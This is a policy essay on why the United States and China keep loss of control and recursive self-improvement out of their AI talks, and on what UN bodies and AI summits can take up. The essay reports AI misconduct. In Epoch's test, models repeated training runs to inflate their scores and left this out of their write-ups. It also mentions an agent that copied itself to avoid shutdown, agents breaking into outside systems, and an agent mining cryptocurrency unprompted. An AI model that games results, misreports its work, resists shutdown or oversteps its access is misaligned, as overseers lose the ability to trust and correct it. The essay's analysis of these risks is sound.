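A government may keep loss of control or recursive self-improvement (RSI) out of official talks because it thinks the danger is speculative, meaning that it may never happen. Or it may think the topic is too sensitive to discuss with a rival, however real the danger is. For example, a large asteroid strike this century is speculative, but no government would mind discussing one with a rival. No navy would reveal the position of a missile submarine, although there is nothing speculative about it.

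Officials often blur the distinction between calling a topic speculative and calling it sensitive. "Speculative" is the more convenient word, because a delegate can call a danger theoretical without accusing anyone of spying or admitting a weakness at home. A government's domestic work is a better guide to its reasons. A government that ignores the danger at home too probably doubts it, while for one that studies the danger at home but won't discuss it abroad, sensitivity is the more likely obstacle. By this test, neither China nor the United States treats loss of control as purely speculative, since China's technical bodies include it in their safety framework and the Trump administration reportedly monitors runaway systems.

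### The Chinese response in Geneva

The best-known case of a government dismissing these risks as speculative comes from *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to the report, Chinese delegates at the 2024 Geneva talks dismissed American worries about runaway AI as "academic, almost theoretical" and quickly turned to export controls. The quoted words are the newspaper's summary, not a Chinese official's. The report relies on four unnamed people who attended and quotes no Chinese participant.

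Sullivan gave a milder version of the account on the record, telling the newspaper that Chinese officials regarded misalignment and loss of control as "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading in China. If the account is right, the Americans raised loss of control in Geneva, although their readout does not mention it.

The delegates' instructions may also explain the response. Seth Center, one of the American team's leaders, considers China's "scripted" approach to diplomacy unsuitable for a subject as new as AI, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). A delegate without instructions on loss of control can safely call it theoretical but cannot agree that it is urgent. The word "theoretical" is therefore weak evidence of Beijing's views in 2024, and weaker evidence of its views now.

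### A decisive breakthrough or gradual use

Sullivan attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of where AI is going. The large American laboratories want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Many people in the industry expect that the first company to build AGI will leave every competitor behind because its system will improve itself. Scott Kennedy, a specialist in Chinese business at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese instead see "no single race, but multiple races", in which countries compete to use AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy.

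Anyone who holds the Chinese view has good reason to doubt that loss of control over AI belongs on the agenda of international talks. A ministry that is bringing AI into hospitals and ports already has to deal with leaked patient records and software that fails, which leaves its officials little time for systems that don't exist yet. They may also dislike what the topic implies, because if the first country to reach AGI wins everything, an American policy of denying China advanced chips looks sensible.

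Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He points out that leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and he thinks China is behind because it lacks chips, not because it chose another goal. *Deep mutual distrust* describes Chinese laboratories as being as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals. China's claim and this description could both be accurate, since a government can direct money towards practical uses while its best laboratories pursue something more ambitious.

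A country's own plans don't protect it from a model built elsewhere. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's servers could as easily have entered a hospital network in Shanghai. China has also had smaller incidents. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

American leaders also call these risks speculative. On 13 September 2026, Trump attributed warnings about AI to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Eleven days later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for human control of AI. The two governments had partly swapped the positions their delegations took in Geneva. Some people outside politics also have doubts about RSI, including the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) in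 *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

### Tests of automated AI research in 2026

By October 2026, researchers had measured parts of the ability that RSI depends on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen them. The model under test proposed experiments but wrote no code. A separate model, the same in every run, carried them out and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

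They then compared how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human.

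The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can grow faster than scores because progress on a task slows as the easy gains run out. For example, if an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that reaches 100 in 20 hours is twice as efficient but may finish only a few points ahead.

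TasteVal also found little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. No human submission did either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to the short tasks as to the models. The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of this drop.

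*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more open-ended problem set by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

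Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training. After Epoch corrected for that, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also fell short of the human technique's gain.

Both original models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

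These tests make it hard to dismiss AI-run AI research as theoretical. Models can already plan experiments on well-defined problems more efficiently than good human researchers, but no model has independently produced a better successor. Anthropic acknowledged in June that full recursive self-improvement had not happened, though it thought this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to the news site The Decoder.

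The tests also can't show whether faster research would cause runaway progress in capabilities, because large training runs would still need time and chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability of runaway progress from better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that results from a single chip carry over to the much larger experiments at leading laboratories.

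A model's skill at research is also no evidence that it will escape control. The inflated write-ups in Epoch's test are more relevant to that danger, because a company that relied on the two models' reports would have believed that both had succeeded. The hypothetical company in the first section lost control in much the same way.

A Chinese official could accept all of this and still call it an American problem. TasteVal included three Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, but none was at the frontier when released. The official might then ask why China should help manage a danger that American companies are creating.

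### What a rival could learn

Even officials who take the danger seriously may not want to discuss it with a rival, because details about automated research would reveal how fast a laboratory was moving. A frank account of a control failure might also reveal to a spy which of the laboratory's monitoring systems had missed the problem.

Chinese officials would also have reason to keep their computing capacity secret. *Deep mutual distrust* cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. How fast Chinese laboratories could automate research depends partly on their chips, so officials who discussed this honestly would also reveal to Washington how well its export controls were working.

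Suspicion extends to unofficial talks. Chinese participants want more of them, but American officials allege that China sends spies, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

A useful conversation doesn't have to include secrets. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own development. TasteVal and Epoch's results are public, so both delegations could discuss how a government should respond to such results without revealing anything about their own laboratories. That would not help with a warning about a particular laboratory, which is the information a rival would value most.

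### Safety as a pretext

Many people in Beijing suspect that American talk of AI safety is meant to keep China behind. Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their suspicion has some logic. If American laboratories are a year ahead and both countries stop work for six months, the Americans will still be a year ahead afterwards. China may fall further behind if American companies go on installing chips during the pause while export controls prevent China from doing the same.

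An essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei added to the suspicion on 12 September 2026. He called for a global slowdown and wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also called for blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering" and that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

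But the American government had not proposed the slowdown, and Trump rejected it the next day. Beijing therefore has more reason to be suspicious of chip controls, which are government policy, than of the slowdown. Developers may gain from warning that a model could escape their control, but the warning can still be correct, and China's leaders need to know whether it is.

China has often asked Washington to ease chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. *Deep mutual distrust* quotes an adviser to the Chinese government who thinks this condition may no longer be necessary, because Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April. Beijing has also hesitated to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, partly because it fears they would create new security vulnerabilities, according to NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign policy organisation. Fudan University reports that Trump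 explained the hesitation after the May summit by saying the Chinese "want to develop their own". If Beijing is reluctant to buy even the chips on offer, offering more of them might not secure much cooperation on safety. However, the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, so Beijing might respond differently if Washington lifted all its controls.

Some Americans also suspect that when China says it is behind in AI, it is preparing to ask for concessions before it agrees to anything. They recall that Beijing presented itself as the weaker party when it joined the World Trade Organization and in its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington now thinks the resulting agreements put American companies at a disadvantage.

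The Chinese and American governments also each consider the other the source of the danger. In his September essay on AI risks, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. American officials worry about Chinese copies of American models that lack the original safeguards. If the two governments agreed to discuss "AI risk", each might arrive with a list of complaints about the other.

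Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the presidents could ease the problem simply by acknowledging that AI is a risk to both countries. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) make the compatible argument that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the technology's dangers. The article also blames Washington for the race, a claim unlikely to persuade Americans.

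### Model copying and requests for access

The most concrete American fear about access is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It can give a company much of a rival's performance at a fraction of the cost. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, but did not accuse Beijing of approving them. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency said Chinese laboratories were probably acting with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called distillation standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese laboratories.

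Distillation makes even a well-meant request for access hard to grant. A Chinese team that wanted to check whether an American model would resist shutdown might need to ask it thousands of questions. The answers would show how safe the model was but would also be good training data for another model. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably "involve intellectual property theft".

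But the dispute is also a reason to talk about safety. The White House complained in its memo that copying strips away a model's security protections. If that is right, a copy of an American model may lack the original's safeguards against helping terrorists, and the copy's developer may put it online for anyone to download. Neither government can deal with this risk by testing only its own companies' models.

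China, for its part, does not want foreigners inside its models. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, sets three conditions for cooperation with the United States:

- **Reciprocity.** The two countries can exchange methods for testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents. China would not accept American test results as an international standard, or "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
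- **Boundaries.** The talks can cover serious dangers, including cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control in autonomous systems. They should not become a reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats.
- **Openness.** The United Nations and other international bodies should have a role, and developing countries should help to write the rules and share in the benefits.

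These are one scholar's conditions, not Beijing's official terms, but they help show where an agreement might fail. Her reciprocity condition and the American fear of copying lead to the same arrangement, in which each country tests its own models and the two compare methods. Openness is harder for Washington to accept, because the White House objects to anything that looks like global governance.

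Cai's list of acceptable subjects includes loss of control but not RSI. The inspections needed to enforce a limit on the pace of RSI would probably breach her conditions, because they would cover cloud services and the engineering records she wants to keep closed.

### Limits on the thing both sides want to win

A limit on RSI would also affect the competition more directly than any topic the two governments have accepted. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons required neither country to give up a weapon. If self-improving AI would give its owner a lead that keeps growing, a limit on it would restrict what the two countries are mainly competing for. Trump thinks "whoever wins AI wins", and a president who believes this has little reason to let a rival help decide how fast his country's companies may advance.

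People who expect a decisive breakthrough therefore take RSI more seriously but find it harder to negotiate about. People who expect gradual change would lose less by agreeing to a limit, but they see less need for one. This may be why neither government has pushed to discuss RSI, although some people in each worry about it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in September that the United States and China should not risk losing control of AI in their race to dominate it. He told Fortune that a deal would be "like a one-page document". His argument works if leaders think the winner might lose control of AI. But a government that trusts its own laboratories to be careful, and distrusts the other side's, can use the same fear as a reason to win the race. A one-page deal would also have to leave out almost everything that makes a limit difficult, such as which work it covers and who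 may inspect it.

Even talks that began with definitions or warning signs would make people think of limits, and domestic opponents might attack the talks as a first step towards them.

### Domestic politics and company interests

Trump's comments in September were partly about domestic regulation. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that he accepted that AI needed some rules but did not say which, and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, defended the administration's light-touch approach to regulation the same weekend. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump's allies considered the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving, and Congress was too divided to act. An American negotiator could hardly offer China a limit that the White House and Congress would not impose at home. Trump's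 position was not entirely fixed, since he spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen, but he gave no details then either.

Talking to China is less controversial in Washington than regulating American companies. When Semafor asked senators in May about the planned dialogue, the Republican James Lankford supported it and the Democrat Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to it. Blumenthal's objection shows that opinion does not divide neatly by party. That month, however, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

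Companies have reasons to support some restrictions on AI and oppose others. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed a coordinated slowdown. But a few months earlier, Bessent's private recommendation that the government review new models had caused a backlash in Silicon Valley, and the White House assured the industry that reviews would be voluntary. A coordinated slowdown would also hold back a company's competitors, whereas a review might delay only its own model. Companies also face pressure from investors to keep improving their models. In May investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, a price that is hard to justify if its models stop improving.

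Even at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, some people worry that Beijing could use talks to hamper American companies just before their greatest success. Two people in the industry told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were recommending deals on specific risks instead of one broad agreement.

China's growth plans create different limits. Under its "AI Plus" initiative, Beijing wants factories, hospitals, schools and transport systems to adopt AI quickly, and cheap open-source models are important to the plan. Strict rules on such models would slow the initiative. A rule on self-improvement would affect it less, because a hospital that uses AI to read scans does not need the model to design its own successor. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Chinese companies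 that hope to catch up through automated research might object, but the hospitals and factories at the centre of AI Plus would have little reason to.

### What new evidence could change

Some of these reasons depend on facts that researchers can test, while others depend on how the two governments behave.

| Reason for keeping the topic out | What could weaken it | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
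| RSI may never happen | A model invents a training technique as good as an unseen human one | Several years with no original results |
| The danger is an American one | A serious escape by a Chinese model | A growing gap between the two countries' models |
| Talks would reveal secrets | Useful exchanges that rely on public research | Proof that one laboratory has a much faster method |
| Safety is a pretext | A costly American rule for American companies | New chip controls presented as safety measures |
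| Access would lead to copying | Each side tests its own models and compares methods | More cases of distillation |
| A limit would give up the prize | Signs that a lead in RSI would be small or brief | Signs that it would last and grow |

The same result can make a topic less speculative and more sensitive. Suppose Epoch repeats its test in 2027 and a model matches the human technique without having seen it. Officials could no longer call automated research speculative. But the company that owned the model would have a more valuable secret, and its government would have a stronger reason to protect the lead. Better evidence might therefore lead officials who now dismiss RSI as speculative to refuse to discuss it because it is too sensitive.

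Evidence for loss of control more often comes from accidents. If a model breaks out of a test and damages a hospital's network, the incident shows that the danger is real but not that anyone gained from it. This makes the risk harder to dismiss as speculative and gives a rival less to envy. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, doubted before the Washington summit that the two countries would agree on concrete joint steps, and said that progress "might also need some accident or crisis". But an accident could also start a quarrel over blame, particularly if one country's model did the damage in the other.

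## What the United Nations and the AI summits can take up

Either government can keep a topic out of talks between two, but in talks among many, a government that dislikes a topic usually can't stop others from raising it. What the participants can do about the topic depends on who takes part, the forum's mandate (the subjects its founding text allows) and how the forum makes decisions.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it may discuss | How it decides |
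|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | governments, companies and researchers that the host invites | whatever the host chooses | each government signs the final text or declines |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who do not represent governments | AI outside the military | the experts write a report but do not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | all 193 member states, with companies and others | AI outside the military | no vote; the co-chairs write a summary |
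| UN General Assembly | all 193 member states | almost anything | a vote, which does not bind states |
| UN Security Council | 15 member states | threats to international peace and security | nine votes and no veto; can bind every state |

Suppose Norway wanted states to agree that no AI system may copy itself without human approval. At a summit, Norway could persuade the host to put the rule in the draft, but the United States could decline to sign. In the General Assembly, Norway could win the vote against American opposition, as Mexico did with its resolution on AI in nuclear command, but the rule would not bind the United States, which has the leading laboratories. In the Security Council, the United States could veto the rule.

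Membership also affects what members want to discuss. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their ministers can do little about tests in a Californian laboratory, but their countries may badly need affordable AI and people trained to use it.

### Catastrophic risk in the four summit declarations

Catastrophic risk was most prominent at the first AI summit, in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and no government at the meeting refused. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic description of loss of control.

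Governments issued two main texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the first, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. In the second, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had, warning of models that could "evade human oversight", including through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. The agent described in the first section, which copied itself to avoid being shut down, fits this description almost exactly. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

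The Seoul ministers also wanted to work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds and doesn't mention catastrophic harm. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which concerns false and misleading content.

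About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement, while the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned against heavy regulation. Britain's complaint was partly that the text said too little about danger. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

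In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration is mostly about access to AI, economic growth, skills and scientific research, and relies on voluntary initiatives. It has no sentence on catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley declaration.

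The change happened partly because each host chose its own theme. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted AI to serve development. As more countries joined, more participants shared India's priorities.

The change of president in Washington mattered too. Biden's administration had supported the language on safety, while Vance argued against that emphasis in Paris. The number of signatories alone can't explain the weaker wording, because the Seoul ministers' group was almost as large as Bletchley's and used more specific language.

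Some of the technical work also moved to a scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley participants had backed. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and he and his colleagues published editions before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Governments could leave the details of loss of control over AI to that report. But because scientists wrote it, delegates can't cite it as a commitment by their own governments.

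### Governments return to safety after the Hugging Face hack

Loss of control returned to joint statements in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, but outside the summit series. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They noted that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real systems, and insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

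The signatories asked for three things:

- Companies should have to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain the expertise to evaluate models.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

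The signatories included Norway, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

The leaders did not mention recursive self-improvement, although a "capability threshold" could cover it. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three organisations that work on AI governance urged states to limit recursive self-improvement. Brakel (2026) made the same demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in *We must pressure AI companies*. Even a coalition without the two leading AI powers preferred to talk about controlling frontier models in general.

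In November France tried to involve the companies directly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in which the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in talks in Paris had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

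OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. France got a promise about loss of control from American companies whose government rejects global rules. But the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text "lacks teeth". Even a company that installs an off switch in good faith may be unable to stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

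### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It limited both to the non-military domain.

The panel's 40 members summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report. The report should be useful to policymakers but must not prescribe policies. The Trump administration still opposed the panel. When the Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach by the United Nations.

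The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, can take up loss of control because its mandate covers risks and its members don't need instructions from a ministry. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack. A government can reject such a warning, but its diplomats can no longer say that only companies and campaigners are worried.

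The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other groups. Its purpose is to share experience and discuss cooperation. The Assembly gave it a broad list of topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and technical effects
- ways to make different countries' rules compatible
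- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The first session met on these terms in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Loss of control is not on the list by name. A delegate could easily raise it under human oversight, but another could use the same heading to discuss a bank that lets software reject loan applications. Getting further is hard because the dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated text, so no government has to state whether it accepts loss of control as a shared risk.

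Excluding military matters probably made both bodies easier to create, since armed forces don't want outside experts studying their systems. But a company and an army may use the same general-purpose model. The panel can study whether the model hides its mistakes from the company's engineers, but its mandate doesn't cover how the army's senior officers would cope with the same fault.

Other parts of the United Nations do deal with military AI, including the General Assembly's disarmament committee and the Security Council. At a Council meeting in November 2026, Pakistan called for nuclear decisions to remain strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

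### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The country holding the Security Council's presidency, which changes every month, can usually arrange a meeting on a subject of its choice. Britain used its turn to hold the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Council of existential threats if people misused AI, particularly in the military, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

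A year later, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loss of control had become a main subject. By then, Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over the five days of the attack, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests.

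Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He proposed that countries begin with a measure they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system, Roytburg reports. Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

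Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting and international cooperation. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as three global threats. Bengio argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release. He said governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and international agreements to guarantee technical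 safety measures.

The part of Bengio's proposal most relevant to RSI is the condition that a system be safe to train. Unlike a rule about release, it would cover a model that a company uses only to design its successor. It is harder for governments to accept than Altman's incident reports because it would require them to look inside laboratories.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, wanted people to keep control at every stage of AI's design and development, including over "the speed and nature" of future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). His proposal goes further than anything the United States and China have discussed in public. But he warned that a few countries must not set the pace for everyone else, and wanted the decisions to be made in UN forums open to all states.

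Amodei, Altman and Bengio all asked for incident reporting despite their different interests, which makes their agreement more useful to governments looking for a first topic. Amodei and Altman lead companies that sell closed models, and Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two men favour. Bengio, a scientist, sells no such models and told the Council that the companies could slow down without waiting for each other.

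The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not have to choose between these proposals. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told it that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Given these positions, the Council can probably keep discussing loss of control, but the United States would almost certainly veto a binding resolution to limit AI development.

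### Why the United States rejects global rules

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also warned against regulation, and he refused strict rules at home.

The American objection is partly practical. The United States has many of the leading laboratories but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. Countries with no frontier companies could vote for strict limits and lose little themselves, or ask for access to American technology in return for their support. The UN is also slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes many of its deliberative processes as products of "an era of telegrams". The Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

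Other governments answer that they share the risk whether or not they have a laboratory. An AI agent that escapes from an American company could damage a hospital in Nairobi, and Kenya would have had no say in how the company tested it. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued in the Council that governments could not ignore the laboratories' leaders, "because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the Group of 20 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. But the group works by consensus, so the United States could weaken or block the standards there too.

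The United States is willing to make some agreements on AI with other countries. It signed the New Delhi declaration, and in the week of the Council meeting Bessent had already proposed incident warnings to China. It also leads Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative with 35 member countries, according to Quartz. In these arrangements the United States either makes no binding promise or has a large say over the members and the subject. It would have neither advantage in a universal institution that could impose standards.

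### Developing countries' fear of exclusion

Dar told the Security Council that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". He argued that existing gaps would grow if a few countries stayed at the frontier while restrictions held everyone else back. Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip controls or of rules that favour a few closed models.

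American limits on chip sales and on access to Mythos have already made it harder for some countries to build or use advanced AI. A licensing rule could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If every frontier model needed a year of expensive tests, OpenAI could pay for them, but a new company in Lagos or Karachi might not be able to.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave the Council a related example. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-source Chinese model. This suggests that open models can help defenders, but not that every open model is safe to publish, because an attacker could use the same model.

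In his speech, Dar said he wanted people to control the speed of AI development, but he objected to a few companies or governments setting limits for everyone. The 20 countries' statement partly addresses this concern. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, and for trusted evaluation in every region. But it doesn't explain who would pay, or whether a country that accepted strict tests would get access to the models in return.

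### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers developing countries a forum of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed up to establish it, with headquarters in the city. Pakistan is a founding member. According to Roytburg, no major Western democracy joined. Quartz describes the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica.

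WAICO's stated agenda is mainly to share AI and the skills to use it, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules. Dar described its aim as AI "for good, and for all". At the conference, Xi pledged training programmes for developing countries and presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI.

This appeals to a government that fears American restrictions, but China may impose its own. Quartz reports that in July Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models. If Beijing introduces them, WAICO's members may end up directing Pakistan's complaint about denial of technology at China, their host.

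WAICO could also discuss loss of control, since both Xi and Dar have called for human control of AI. Its members might agree on how to report an incident, or how to test a model before a ministry uses it. But the United States is not a member, so no member could answer for the American laboratories whose agents caused the best-known incidents. China would be the only leading AI power in the talks, and countries that depend on its models and training programmes may hesitate to question Chinese laboratories.

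### What a wide forum gains and loses

Talks on biological misuse should include many countries, because a ban that only the United States and China accepted would leave a terrorist free to work in another country. Most states already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so Amodei had good reason to choose this topic for the first small agreement.

Incident reporting benefits from wider participation for a similar reason. An escaped AI agent may pass through servers in a dozen countries, and a warning sent only from Washington to Beijing does not help the others. A common definition of an incident would also let scientists compare incidents across countries. But involving more countries is slower. Two governments can each designate a phone number, while the UN's 193 members would need to agree on who receives a warning, who may pass it on, and what happens if a recipient uses it to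 attack a computer that nobody has fixed yet.

General principles such as human control also suit the UN and the AI summits. Dozens of states can endorse one without giving anything up, and a small country can then cite it in talks with a large one. The drawback is that such agreements can require very little of the states that sign them, which is why nearly everyone could sign the New Delhi declaration.

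Recursive self-improvement is poorly suited to a universal forum. Few states have a laboratory that could attempt it, and those states are reluctant to describe their progress even to one other government, so they would not describe it to 193 delegations. The forum could still agree on a definition. Limits on the pace of self-improvement would also need the consent of the United States, which opposes them, and the support of countries that suspect the leading states of trying to stay ahead.

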